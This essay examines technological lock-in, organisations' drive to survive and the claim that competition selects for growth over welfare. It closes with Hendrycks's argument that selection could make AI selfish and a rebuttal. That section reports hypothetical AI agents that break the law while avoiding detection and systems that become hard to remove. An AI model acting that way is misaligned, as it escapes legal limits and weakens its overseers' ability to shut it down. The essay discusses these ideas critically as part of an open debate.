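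In a simple example, people choose one after another between two technologies, A and B, each of which becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. The first person would get 10 from A or 4 from B, and chooses A. That makes A slightly better for the second person, while B is still worth 4, so the second person also chooses A, as does everyone after them. After a hundred adoptions, the next person gets 20 from A. If the first hundred people had all chosen B, the next person would get 34 from B.

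Everyone in the line chooses rationally, yet A yields a total of 1,495 over the first hundred adopters, when B would have yielded 1,885. If everyone had adopted B, the first thirty people would each have been worse off, and the gains would have gone to those who came later. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, had already pointed out that the overall result can be inefficient even when every individual choice is rational.

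In the same example, getting people to use B costs more after many have adopted A. Suppose a government pays each adopter of B just enough to make up the difference. If it starts at once, it pays the first person 6 and each later person a little less, until B can compete without the subsidy after twenty adoptions, for a total of 63. If it waits until a hundred people have adopted A, it has to pay the next person 16 and keep paying until 54 people have switched to B, for a total of about 435.

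In this example A was bound to win, but people usually have different tastes, and then chance matters. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes two types of people who arrive in random order, one preferring A and the other B. Suppose each type values its favourite by 5 points more, and every adoption makes a technology 0.1 points better for everyone. People who prefer A will then choose B once B is more than 50 adoptions ahead (5 divided by 0.1), and vice versa. Until then, the lead goes up and down like the number of heads minus tails in a series of coin tosses. That difference eventually passes any limit, and from then on every newcomer chooses the leading technology, whatever their taste.

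Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, called this outcome lock-in. He concluded that knowing supply and demand is not enough to predict which technology will win, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not dislodge the winner.

### Is lock-in common?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accepted that this could happen but doubted that it often does. They wanted proof that a better alternative existed, that people knew about it at the time, and that switching would have been worth the cost. When all three are true, somebody can usually make money by fixing the problem. For example, a company that owned technology B could spend 63 on discounts for the first twenty customers and charge later ones more, because B's total benefits over a hundred adopters are 390 higher than A's.

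Liebowitz and Margolis also re-examined the standard examples, two of which *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* cites as cases of momentum: the QWERTY keyboard, which outlasted August Dvorak's rival layout, and the VHS video recorder, which beat Betamax. They found that the best-known evidence for Dvorak's keyboard came from wartime tests he was involved in, and that a government test in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists. VHS could record for longer than Betamax, which customers cared about.

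Defenders of the idea of lock-in, such as the economic historian Paul David, replied that this standard rules out most cases by definition. After a hundred people have adopted A, a government may rightly decide that paying 435 is not worthwhile. Liebowitz and Margolis would then see no failure to correct, even if almost everyone wished the early adopters had chosen differently.

The suggestion about discounts also requires an owner, and nobody owns a railway gauge, the distance between the rails. The encyclopedia entry *path dependence* notes that a gauge is worth more to a railway when more of the connecting lines use it. In 1845 a British commission tested trains on the two main gauges. The broad-gauge trains performed better, but the commission recommended the narrow gauge, largely because Britain already had far more of it. The Great Western Railway converted its last broad-gauge track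 to the narrow gauge in 1892.

Liebowitz and Margolis seem to be right about keyboards and video recorders, which people can replace one at a time. Their argument is weaker for systems that alter their surroundings. *Momentum*, a teaching text on Andrew Feenberg's website, gives the example of American cars. Cities removed their tram lines and builders put up distant suburbs, so the dense neighbourhoods that trams once served are no longer there. Liebowitz and Margolis's objection also concerns whether the winning technology is worse, and Hughes's momentum does not depend on that, because even the best possible grid would be hard to change.

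### Coal, oil and gas

Gregory Unruh, a scholar of business and the environment, coined the term "carbon lock-in" in 2000 to describe how fossil-fuel technologies and the institutions around them reinforce each other. Fuel taxes pay for roads, for example, and the roads encourage more driving, which brings in more fuel tax. Economies can therefore keep burning fossil fuels long after people know the harm this does and have alternatives.

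A large system is hard to stop or redirect in large part because the money to build it has already been spent. Suppose a coal plant needs $30 per megawatt-hour for fuel and staff and another $30 to repay the cost of building it. A new wind farm that needs $45 in total is cheaper than a new coal plant, but it can't undersell the old one, because even an owner who doesn't care about coal does better by running the plant at any price above $30 than by closing it. Keeping the plant open would be sensible if the price covered the harm to people downwind and to everyone affected by a warmer climate, but it usually doesn't.

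In 2019 Dan Tong and colleagues estimated how much carbon dioxide the world's existing power plants, factories, vehicles and buildings would emit if people ran them for as long as they usually do. Their central estimate was 658 billion tonnes, more than half of it from electricity. In 2022 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, drew partly on the same work and put the figure at 660 billion. The panel also estimated that for an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5 °C, the world could emit only about 510 billion tonnes from 2020 onwards.

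Researchers call these emissions "committed", which makes them sound more certain than they are. Tong's estimates ranged from 226 billion to 1,479 billion tonnes, depending on how long and how hard owners run their equipment. People can change both, and in some countries they have.

### Systems that ended or turned

Sovacool and colleagues add three later phases to Hughes's scheme: reconfiguration, in which a mature system adapts and its managers mostly keep control; contestation, in which others challenge that control; and decline. They think many systems alternate between reconfiguration and contestation without ever reaching decline, and they note that established systems rarely disappear altogether. They chose their cases to illustrate the phases, so the cases can show how decline happens but not how often.

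American streetcars came closest to disappearing entirely. Around 1915, unlicensed taxis called jitneys began taking their passengers. The streetcar companies used the law to put most jitneys out of business, but this helped them only briefly. Buses became faster and more comfortable, and the number of cars rose from 8.1 million in 1920 to 23.1 million in 1929. Streetcars provided all the public transport in American cities in 1914, but by 1937 only 4 per cent of the cities with public transport relied on them alone. French railways still run, though their share of the country's overland freight fell from over 70 per cent in the 1920s to under 40 per cent by the 1970s.

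British coal took much longer to decline. The London smog of 1952 killed thousands and led to clean-air laws, and households switched to gas for heating. In the 1980s Margaret Thatcher's government defeated a year-long miners' strike against pit closures. After the government privatised electricity in the 1990s, new gas plants displaced about fifty million tonnes of coal. Coal still generated around 40 per cent of Britain's electricity in 2012. A carbon tax, pollution rules and subsidised wind farms then removed it within twelve years, and the last coal plant, Ratcliffe-on-Soar, closed on 30 September 2024.

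American manufacturers of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer lobbied against limits for years. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. By then the evidence of damage had grown, and the company had substitutes in development. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside it, and a fund later helped poorer countries pay for the change. Many of the same companies later sold the replacements. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut them back too.

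American utilities lost their momentum in a less deliberate way. Hirsh and Sovacool date the start of the decline to the 1960s, when turbines stopped becoming more efficient and the largest units kept breaking down. Fuel prices jumped in 1973, and utilities had to ask for rate increases, which angered customers. In 1978 a little-noticed section of a law passed by Congress encouraged small independent plants, many of which sold both electricity and leftover heat. These plants proved competitive, which undermined the case for monopoly. The share of American generating capacity owned by companies other than utilities rose from 1.5 per cent in 1992 to 34.7 per cent in 2003. Bankers, equipment makers and universities found that they could work as well with the newcomers as with the utilities.

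The grid kept operating throughout, but the ownership of power plants changed, as did the kinds of plants being built. These changes met a setback when California suspended competition and other states slowed their plans after a power crisis in 2000 and 2001.

### What made reversal possible

In all of these cases people kept the service, whether it was transport, electricity or cold food, and a substitute for the old arrangement was available, or nearly so, before that arrangement ended. The cases are evidence against the idea that society helplessly follows its machines, which Hughes rejected when he wrote that systems are not "driverless vehicles carrying society to destinations unknown and perhaps undesired". They are much weaker evidence about whether people could give up a service altogether.

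Many of the old system's supporters could also make money without it. A bank can lend to a wind farm, and DuPont could sell a different chemical. Coal miners had fewer options and fought the hardest, but they lost, partly because the government and the electricity companies no longer needed them. Resistance from one group thus seems less of an obstacle than an alliance whose members all still gain from the system.

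Law mattered in most of the cases, though often not as anyone planned. Congress did not intend to break up the utilities' monopoly in 1978. The streetcars declined mainly because passengers preferred something else. Change happened in all of these cases, though. A fair test would also include countries that had substitutes and suitable laws but still failed to change, and none of these studies does that. South Africa may become such a case. From 2011 the government bought more than 5,000 megawatts of capacity from independent projects, and the prices bid for solar and wind power fell by more than half in three years. Eskom, the state-owned monopoly, responded by delaying the contracts, and in 2018 Sovacool and colleagues could not tell who would prevail.

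### Resistance without a goal

A power grid depends on people supplying fuel and repairing lines every day, and it would fail quickly if they stopped. The word "momentum" therefore fits it poorly, because in physics a moving body keeps going until something stops it. Sovacool and colleagues similarly describe continuity as the work of those who benefit from the present system and spend resources to protect it.

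But the people who keep a system going need not be trying to preserve it. The hundred-and-first person in Arthur's line chooses A because it is worth 20, and the owner of the old coal plant runs it because it covers its costs. In both cases, the technology's persistence is a side effect. The streetcar companies that took legal action against the jitneys, however, were trying to preserve their system, and apparently so was Eskom. An observer can't tell from a system's resistance to change alone whether it is deliberate or a side effect, and the explanation may involve both.

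The difference matters to reformers because paying off a company can end its opposition but will not bring back a dense neighbourhood or retrain an engineer. California offers a rough version of the earlier test of whether a board values its company's independence for its own sake. When the state opened its electricity market in the 1990s, the utilities won the right to charge customers for expensive plants that competition would have made nearly worthless. That money should have made little difference to the utilities if they cared above all about keeping their monopoly, but it could have led them to accept the new market if they mainly wanted to recover their investment.

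## Do organisations put their survival before their purpose?

People who deliberately defend a large technological system usually do so from inside a company, an agency or a ministry. It was the streetcar companies, for example, that took the jitneys to court. It therefore matters whether such organisations generally put their survival before the job they were created to do. Sociologists call it goal displacement when an organisation shifts from its stated purpose to maintaining itself, or to means that its members treat as ends.

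### Careers, rules and allies

Robert Michels, a German sociologist and disappointed socialist, gave the classic account in *Political Parties* (1911). He studied the German Social Democrats because a party that preached equality and revolution seemed least likely to fall under a cautious elite. But a mass party needs full-time organisers, editors and treasurers. Many of these officials had been manual workers, and losing their posts could mean going back to the factory. Bismarck had outlawed the party's organisations from 1878 to 1890, and a failed uprising might bring another ban. The officials therefore came to see anything that endangered the party as reckless.

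In August 1914 the party's deputies voted to fund the war. A few days earlier, two of its leaders had taken party money to Zurich in case the government banned it. The leaders were clearly worried about the party's survival, but many deputies also believed that Russia was about to invade, so the vote doesn't prove Michels right.

The sociologist Robert K. Merton described a different mechanism in 1940. A bureaucracy needs its staff to follow rules reliably, so it trains them to do so and promotes those who do. Some of them come to care more about a rule than about its purpose. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused him citizenship because the expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence in the United States. Putting rules before their purpose need not help an organisation survive, since pointless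 refusals make enemies.

Philip Selznick found a third mechanism, the need to keep allies, in the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that Congress created in 1933 to build dams, control floods, make fertiliser and sell cheap electricity. Private power companies fought it, and it had few allies in the region. According to Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the authority won some by handing its farm programme to the local agricultural colleges, which had close ties to an organisation of better-off farmers. He called this co-optation, bringing outsiders into an organisation's decisions to head off a threat. To keep its new allies happy, the TVA sided with them against other federal agencies that were trying to help poor tenant farmers, and it dropped a plan to keep wide strips of land around its reservoirs in public ownership.

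The allies also defended the TVA in Washington, which helped protect the electricity programme. The TVA's leaders therefore arguably gave up a lesser purpose to save a greater one, though the tenant farmers, who lost out under the bargain, might have ranked the two differently.

### After polio

The March of Dimes is a useful case because it achieved its purpose. President Franklin Roosevelt, whom polio had left unable to walk unaided, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 and put his former law partner, Basil O'Connor, in charge. Its fundraising campaign, the March of Dimes, collected small gifts from tens of millions of Americans. The foundation had 3,100 local chapters and spent the money on research and on care for polio patients.

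In 1951 Jonas Salk, a scientist paid by the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, began developing a polio vaccine. According to *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008), the foundation's president, Basil O'Connor, later told a colleague, Melvin Glasser, that he was like the head of General Motors and "my automobile is going to be declared obsolete". He asked Glasser to take charge of worrying about the foundation's future.

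In early 1954, more than a year before anyone knew that the vaccine worked, the foundation had Gallup survey 2,000 members of the public and a Columbia University bureau interview another 1,000, along with 234 chapter leaders. The results suggested that the foundation could probably expand into other health programmes if it kept its chapters and its middle-class volunteers. David Sills, who worked at the Columbia bureau, published *The Volunteers* in 1957. The book is mostly about the local chapters, according to a review in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine. Sills argued that an organisation that reaches its goal can move on to another, and he called this a succession of goals. He thought the foundation was well placed to do this because many volunteers already saw it as more than a polio charity.

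O'Connor said that closing would be a "criminal disservice to the American people". Glasser drew up 28 criteria for a new mission. One was that the disease should threaten people of every class and region, which would suit a charity that relied on small gifts. He also looked for problems that other agencies were neglecting. The leaders considered old age, which Glasser thought a huge public health concern, but rejected it partly because they expected it to bore the chapters. In July 1958 they announced a programme that covered arthritis, birth defects and other disorders as well as polio, although an existing arthritis charity had asked them to wait a year. Time's *Foundation Fight* described the spectacle of two well-meaning foundations quarrelling over who had the franchise to help the sick.

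Donations peaked at more than $64 million in 1954 and then fell for ten years. By 1959 the chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for the care of polio patients. The National Foundation's *NF New Patient Aid Policy* (1959) limited most adults to two years of help after they fell ill, with exceptions for the most severely paralysed. Its stated aim was to use resources where they would best serve everyone in the expanded programme. Toomey Gazette's *An Editorial* (1959), which polio patients wrote in reply, expressed overwhelming gratitude but said many of them still had to "plead for time". In January 1960 Eleanor Roosevelt, the president's widow, told newspaper readers that March of Dimes money would pay for the care of old polio cases for a long time, according to the Eleanor Roosevelt Papers (1960). O'Connor ended the patient aid programme that year.

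### Self-preservation or a good use of a working charity?

The foundation's leaders wanted it to persist, because they set out to keep it going before they knew what it would do next. NASA's managers, in Winner's account, looked for missions in much the same way. But someone who owns a good factory also looks for something else to make when demand for the old product ends, and customers may be glad of the result. In its own history, the March of Dimes credits itself with campaigning for rubella vaccination, newborn screening and folic acid, and with funding a researcher who developed an early treatment for premature babies' lungs. It also admits that a campaign begun in 2003 missed its target of cutting the rate of premature birth by at least 15 per cent by 2010, and that the rate kept rising.

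These results can't settle the matter without an estimate of what would have happened if the foundation had closed. Its donors might have given to other charities, and its volunteers might have joined them. The polls asked people whether they would support a new programme, not what they would do if the foundation closed. The long fall in donations suggests that many donors cared more about polio than about the foundation, and that less of its capacity carried over to the new programme than the polls had implied.

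O'Connor's handling of the arthritis programme gives some evidence of what he would have done if another organisation could do the work equally well. In 1964 he gave the programme up to a reorganised arthritis charity, whose new president came from his own staff. A man who cared only about his organisation's size would have been less willing to do this, though the organisation was short of money at the time and kept its birth defects programme.

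Management writers in the tradition of Peter Drucker think the leaders should have stopped. The Drucker Institute's *When the Mission Has Been Met* argues that managers who have fulfilled a mission should disband rather than look for other good to do. The campaign group Freedom to Marry did this in 2016, after the Supreme Court had legalised same-sex marriage throughout the United States. Closing the polio foundation in 1955 would have been harder on the people it served, because thousands still needed care. The foundation would probably have been truest to its original purpose if it had spent whatever it could still raise on those patients and closed when they no longer needed it. Babies with birth defects might well have been worse off if it had. Moving to a new goal therefore seems to have both preserved the foundation and been useful, but much of the harm fell on paralysed adults.

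### The official who wants a bigger budget

In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen, who had worked in the Pentagon, built a general theory on the assumption that the head of a government bureau tries to maximise its budget, because pay, power and prestige tend to rise with it. In his account, the bureau is the only supplier of its service and the only party that knows the costs, so it can make the legislature an all-or-nothing offer.

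Suppose a bureau inspects bridges at a cost of $10,000 each. The first inspection is worth $20,000 to the legislature, and the value of each further one falls steadily until the 2,000th is worth nothing. The legislature would do best to buy 1,000 inspections, which would be worth $15 million in total and cost $10 million, for a gain of $5 million. The bureau instead offers 2,000 inspections for $20 million or none at all. Those 2,000 inspections are worth $20 million in total, so the legislature has no reason to refuse, but the public gains nothing and the bureau ends up twice as large as it should be.

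The studies that André Blais and Stéphane Dion collected in *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991) indicate that officials usually ask for bigger budgets, but there is much less evidence that they gain personally when they get them. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap, for example, found in 1989 that the growth of an American federal agency had very little effect on its employees' salaries.

Legislators can also weaken the all-or-nothing offer by calling in auditors, comparing one bureau with another or asking for a price per inspection. Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, questioned the motive Niskanen assumed, arguing that senior officials would rather have interesting work close to ministers than a large staff to manage. From 1988 the British government moved most of its civil servants into separate executive agencies, and many senior officials went along with it, which fits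 Dunleavy's view better than Niskanen's. Niskanen later narrowed his claim, saying that officials try to maximise the part of the budget that exceeds the minimum cost of the work. Even if his original model were right, it would explain why bureaus grow rather than why they persist.

### How long government agencies last

If organisations generally fight to survive and are good at it, few should disappear. Kaufman (1976) examined this for the American federal government in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*. Of 175 agencies that existed in 1923, 148 were still there in 1973, and the other 27, about 15 per cent, had ended.

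Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, arrived at a very different result. He used the government's official manual to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 of them had ended by the close of 1997. (He gives this as 62 per cent, but it is 59 per cent, the figure in Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.)

Most of the difference probably comes from which agencies each man counted. Kaufman's list left out every agency that began after 1923 and ended before 1973. Those already on it in 1923 had often survived their riskiest years. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that an agency's risk of ending peaks about five years after its creation. If a government set up ten agencies every year, and five closed after five years while five lasted for fifty, half of all new agencies would die young. But about nine in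 ten of the agencies existing at any one time would be long-lived, so someone who started with a list of them would mostly see them survive.

Kaufman also looked only at agencies inside the main executive departments, which may be less likely to be abolished than independent ones. Lewis recorded a reorganised agency as terminated if its name, location and functions had all changed, even though its staff and some of its work carried on.

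Agencies often ended because their opponents won power. In Lewis's data, an agency's yearly risk of being ended was about 67 per cent higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when it was created. Agencies created by law were about half as likely to end as those created by executive order. But the legal basis of the US Agency for International Development did not stop a new administration from cancelling most of its programmes in 2025 and moving the rest to the State Department. In Britain between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, while agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to be closed than others.

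Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, followed 63 organisations from Roosevelt's first term. Just over half were gone within twelve years, and only 16, including the TVA, still existed in 2007. Political opponents were responsible for few of the closures, since Democrats controlled the presidency and Congress when 83 per cent of them took place. Eleven of the organisations had an expiry date from the start. Eight had provided emergency relief, and these lasted about eight years on average. An agency that closes when the emergency ends may not have tried to survive.

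### When a company disappears

Companies also disappear often. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied more than 25,000 firms listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a firm as born in the first year it reported sales and dead in the year it stopped. About half the firms disappeared within ten years, though estimates range from seven to twelve depending on the method. That amounts to a risk of roughly 7 per cent a year, which hardly changed with the firm's age.

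But 45 per cent of these deaths were mergers or acquisitions. Bankruptcy accounted for 4.5 per cent and liquidation for 3.5 per cent. Another 15 per cent of the firms had left the stock market, and 28 per cent were in a catch-all category. It is doubtful whether a merger should count as a death, because much of the firm can survive it. The buyer may keep the factories, the staff and even the brand. Shareholders may have welcomed the offer, and managers may have sought it. The database does not distinguish these mergers from those in which the buyer wants only the patents and dismisses everyone.

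Government agencies raise the same difficulty. Greasley and Hanretty (2016) distinguish between ending an agency and ending its policy. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining functions to a new board in the Department of Transportation. That year it also closed the Bureau of Mines and ended most of the bureau's work, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs. Lewis cites both as agencies that ended, although they were too old to be in his count.

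A count of surviving organisations can also mislead in the other direction, by overstating how much has survived. The March of Dimes, founded in 1938, would count as a survivor, although it has changed its name and mission and, by 2008, had cut its 3,100 chapters to 52. Someone who cares about its original purpose would say that much of that purpose ended in 1960, when the foundation stopped helping polio patients.

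### A common drive with limited success

Mortality figures show how often organisations survive, but they are poor evidence of how hard organisations try to survive. Most of the evidence about effort comes from case studies, and scholars are more likely to write a book about a charity that finds a new mission than about one that closes. Still, the motives that Michels and Selznick described are ordinary. Most organisations with paid staff and loyal allies contain people who would lose something if they closed, so some drive to survive is probably very common. It is not always the strongest motive. Alfred Kahn, the economist who chaired the Civil Aeronautics Board, campaigned for the 1978 law that opened American airlines to competition and set a date for the board's abolition.

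Organisations' efforts to survive fail more often than the idea of immortal bureaucracy suggests. Changing mission may not help. American independent agencies that adapted ahead of events were more likely to close than others, although staying the same did not clearly protect agencies either. Older agencies seem safer, possibly because they have learned to defend themselves. But this could also be persistence by selection, in which weak agencies close early and strong ones remain.

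An organisation's work often outlasts the organisation. Lewis notes that the federal government rarely gives up a function, even when it abolishes the agency responsible. Similarly, Chicago still had electricity after Samuel Insull's holding companies collapsed in 1932, because residents still wanted it and other people could run the power stations.

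## Does competition favour systems that put growth above human welfare?

In Cohen's imaginary industry, large plants became common because the firms that had them undersold the rest, whatever their managers intended. Several writers have concluded that competition can push human welfare aside in this way, even when most of the people involved would prefer otherwise. The argument runs as follows:

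1. Firms, states and technologies differ, including in how much they do for people's welfare.
2. Some of these differences affect how fast they grow.
3. They keep their traits over time, or others copy them.
4. Those with traits that aid growth therefore make up more and more of the whole.
5. Doing less for people's welfare aids growth, so it spreads whatever anyone intends.

The first three steps are close to the conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Members of a population must vary, their differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in those traits. These conditions don't depend on genes, so they can hold outside biology. Step 4 follows from them, but they don't establish which traits aid growth. Step 5 is therefore by far the most doubtful step and needs separate evidence.

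### Do firms, states and technologies qualify?

Firms clearly vary and grow at different rates, but their traits do not persist reliably. A new chief executive can reverse a policy within a year, and about half of listed American firms disappear within a decade.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that products on a market meet all three conditions. New products mostly descend from older ones, and customers decide which lines die out. But companies also constantly borrow from competitors. Once every phone maker has copied a good camera, the camera no longer helps one maker outgrow another. Selection therefore has fewer lasting differences to act on than it does among animals, which inherit nearly everything from their parents.

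States are an odder case because they grow and shrink without clearly reproducing. The sociologist Charles Tilly counted about five hundred more or less independent political units in the Europe of 1500 and about twenty-five in 1900. Rulers who could raise more taxes and soldiers had absorbed many of their neighbours, which looks like selection for military strength. Since 1945, though, conquest has rarely eliminated a state, and Luxembourg, which could not hold off any of its neighbours alone, is one of the richest countries. So the traits that help a state last depend partly on the rules other states enforce.

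### Seven per cent against five

Suppose two firms each start with sales of $100 million. One spends 1 per cent of its sales on safer workshops and cleaner chimneys, and grows 7 per cent a year. The other spends 5 per cent and, because of the extra cost, grows 5 per cent a year. After fifty years the first firm has sales of about $2.95 billion, about 2.6 times the second firm's $1.15 billion.

The firm that spends less on welfare now has 72 per cent of the two firms' combined sales, up from half. Average spending on welfare has fallen from 3 per cent of sales to about 2.1 per cent, although neither firm changed its policy. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, describes such changes in general. When every firm keeps its policy, the change in the average equals the covariance between welfare spending and growth, divided by average growth. Covariance measures how much two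 quantities rise and fall together, and here it is negative because the firm that spends more on welfare grows less.

The slower firm is in danger only if the two compete for something limited, such as a fixed number of customers, or if the larger firm uses its size to undercut it or buy it. It has still grown to more than eleven times its original size, and the two firms together now spend about $87 million a year on welfare, up from $6 million.

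The example also assumes that welfare spending slows growth, which isn't always true. In 1913 so many workers quit the Ford Motor Company that it hired about 50,000 people to maintain a workforce of about 14,000. In January 1914 Henry Ford roughly doubled basic pay to five dollars a day, and far fewer workers left, though a recession probably helped too. If the firm that spends more gained 3 percentage points of growth from keeping experienced workers, it would grow 8 per cent a year and end up about 1.6 times as large as its rival.

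Customers can also push companies to put human welfare ahead of growth. Boudry and Friederich point out that airlines have become much safer while competing hard for passengers, helped by regulation and better engineering. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures, the legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy.

Laws can remove the competitive advantage of neglect through either a fine or a spending rule. If a fine cuts the less careful firm's growth by 3 points, to 4 per cent a year, the more careful firm ends up about 1.6 times as large. A rule that makes both firms spend 5 per cent removes the difference between them.

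Competition seems to favour neglect mostly where the people harmed have no way to cost the firm money. A firm may profit from treating its workers well, and passengers can avoid an airline that crashes. Someone who lives downwind of a chimney is often neither a worker nor a customer and usually has to rely on the law. Similarly, airlines' total carbon dioxide emissions kept rising during the decades in which flying became safer.

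### Kaczynski's self-propagating systems

Theodore Kaczynski, who murdered three people and injured 23 with mail bombs between 1978 and 1995, later used a version of the selection argument to predict catastrophe. In *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself* (2011), he defined a self-propagating system as one that tends to promote its own survival and propagation, either by growing or by giving rise to new systems with some of its traits. His examples include wolf packs, corporations, nations and political movements. Such a system can persist through selection without anyone in it intending that result.

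Kaczynski's main example is a forest divided among small rival kingdoms. Those that clear the most land can feed the most people and raise the largest armies. A kingdom that spares its trees out of concern for the future is conquered by one that doesn't. Eventually only reckless kingdoms remain, the forest is gone and all of them collapse. He concluded that natural selection in the short term favours systems that pursue immediate advantage with little regard for later consequences.

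Kaczynski added that such systems come to depend on the larger system around them, because preparing for its breakdown takes resources that competitors put into growth. Fast transport and communication now let a few of them operate worldwide. When a local kingdom ruined its surroundings, people elsewhere carried on, but a struggle between global systems could ruin conditions everywhere. He thought this would almost certainly destroy all complex life. He admitted that he could not prove his propositions and called them "intuitively plausible".

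Another of his examples shows that whether recklessness wins depends on timing. A savings association makes risky property loans during a boom, offers high interest and takes most of a cautious rival's depositors, then goes broke when the boom ends. Suppose the risky association grows 20 per cent a year for nine years and loses 60 per cent in the tenth, while the cautious one grows a steady 8 per cent. The risky one averages higher growth, at 12 per cent a year, but after ten years it is 2.06 times its original size and the cautious one is 2.16 times. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) uses a model with the same property. When a disaster can hit all members of a type at once, long-run selection favours the type with the highest average *logarithm* of growth, which counts large losses heavily.

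At the end of the ninth year, however, the risky association is more than two and a half times as large as the cautious one. If it has already driven its rival out of business, no cautious association is left to take over when it fails. Kaczynski's claim therefore holds where reckless competitors can eliminate careful ones before failing themselves. That is plausible for kingdoms with armies, but it was less true of American savings associations. The government closed 1,043 of about 3,200 between 1986 and 1995, and many of the others survived. The government had also insured their deposits, which made recklessness more profitable because savers could take the higher interest without worrying about the risk.

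Kaczynski considered the objection that the great powers could agree to stop competing destructively, and replied that they had failed to agree on abolishing nuclear weapons or limiting carbon emissions. Those failures are serious, but the Montreal Protocol is a counterexample. Its trade restrictions made it costly for countries to stay out. Chemists had warned in 1974 of the danger to the ozone layer, so governments did not have to learn of it by trial and error alone.

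He also asked why global systems could not cooperate as the cells of an animal do. He answered that animal bodies result from millions of rounds of selection among large populations, while there would be at most a few hundred global systems, and the failure of any one might bring down the rest. This is one of his better arguments, but it also weakens his case. If there are too few global systems for selection to make them cooperative, there may be too few for it to make them reliably reckless. He could reply that they became reckless earlier, when they were small and numerous, but they might also have become used to making treaties then.

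In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, the philosopher Ole Martin Moen (2019) objected that Kaczynski's wider case against technology counted only its harms. Average life expectancy has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century, which Moen attributed to advances such as vaccines, sewers and fertiliser. Kaczynski could leave these benefits out because he judged the same misfortune differently depending on its cause. He thought people without modern technology could accept disease stoically, but he did not extend this to people facing the troubles of industrial life. Kaczynski never defended this standard, and Moen thought his conclusions depended on it.

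Moen also noted that Kaczynski expected an industrial future to bring either human extinction or a comfortable life like that of domestic animals, without showing that these were the only possibilities. This prediction is hard to reconcile with Kaczynski's own view that no society can predict its behaviour for long. But Moen largely accepted the point about competition, agreeing that groups have reason to adopt a technology before anyone can regulate it properly, because others will gain an advantage if they don't. His criticism therefore weakens Kaczynski's verdict on industrial society more than the selection argument. But it is relevant to step 5, since firms and states competed fiercely during the same two centuries in which people came to live much longer.

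### Would selection make AI selfish?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, applied the argument to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that natural selection may come to dominate AI development and that, because it tends to produce selfish behaviour, the most influential AI systems would then be selfish. By "selfish" he meant behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense.

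Hendrycks thought AI systems would easily meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Developers build many different systems, reuse old code and training data in new ones, and copy whatever succeeds. He also expected AI generations to become very short, leaving less time to notice a bad trend.

In one of his examples, companies give their AI agents different limits. Some agents are told never to break the law, and others only to avoid getting caught. The second kind have more options and will sometimes make more money, so other companies adopt them. Similarly, a company is more likely to keep an AI system that is so deeply involved in its daily work that removing it would be a nuisance than one that is easy to switch off. Such systems can become common even if nobody wants a system that resists removal.

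Hendrycks argued that competition already erodes safety, and as evidence compared Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, with later systems. Deep Blue followed rules that people could read. Today's systems learn from data and are more capable, but even their makers often can't explain what they do. The comparison shows that developers have given up transparency for performance, but not that the newer systems are more selfish, since a system can be hard to understand without spreading at anyone's expense.

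His example of evolution outside biology partly weakens his argument. Google's Chrome browser spread because people liked its features, while they abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer as slow and insecure, despite Microsoft's efforts to keep them. Selection by users gave them a better browser. His example of TikTok, whose competitors copied its addictive short videos, supports his argument better, because users helped spread something that many of them might not endorse on reflection.

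### Dogs and nuclear reactors

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets them too, but it has produced many obedient animals because breeders kept aggressive dogs from reproducing. In their view, Hendrycks used a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, but drew conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, AI systems are domesticated, since people decide which models to develop, release and withdraw.

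Boudry and Friederich stress that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could develop AI weapons to be as lethal as possible. Because the breeder's wishes matter, Boudry and Friederich examined whether market competition would make developers select for dangerous traits even if they didn't want them. Besides aviation, they cite nuclear power, which now causes very few deaths for the electricity it supplies, even counting the major accidents. Some critics had expected competition to erode reactor safety. Some analysts think the safety rules are now so strict that they hold the industry back, which would mean regulators have put safety ahead of growth.

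Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate. A reactor can fail in a limited number of well-understood ways, while a general-purpose AI system has many uses and its makers understand it less well. They compare AI developers to farmers before genetics, who knew how to select plants but not how heredity worked. Those farmers sometimes got nasty surprises, such as poisonous potatoes, but they still chose which plants to breed.

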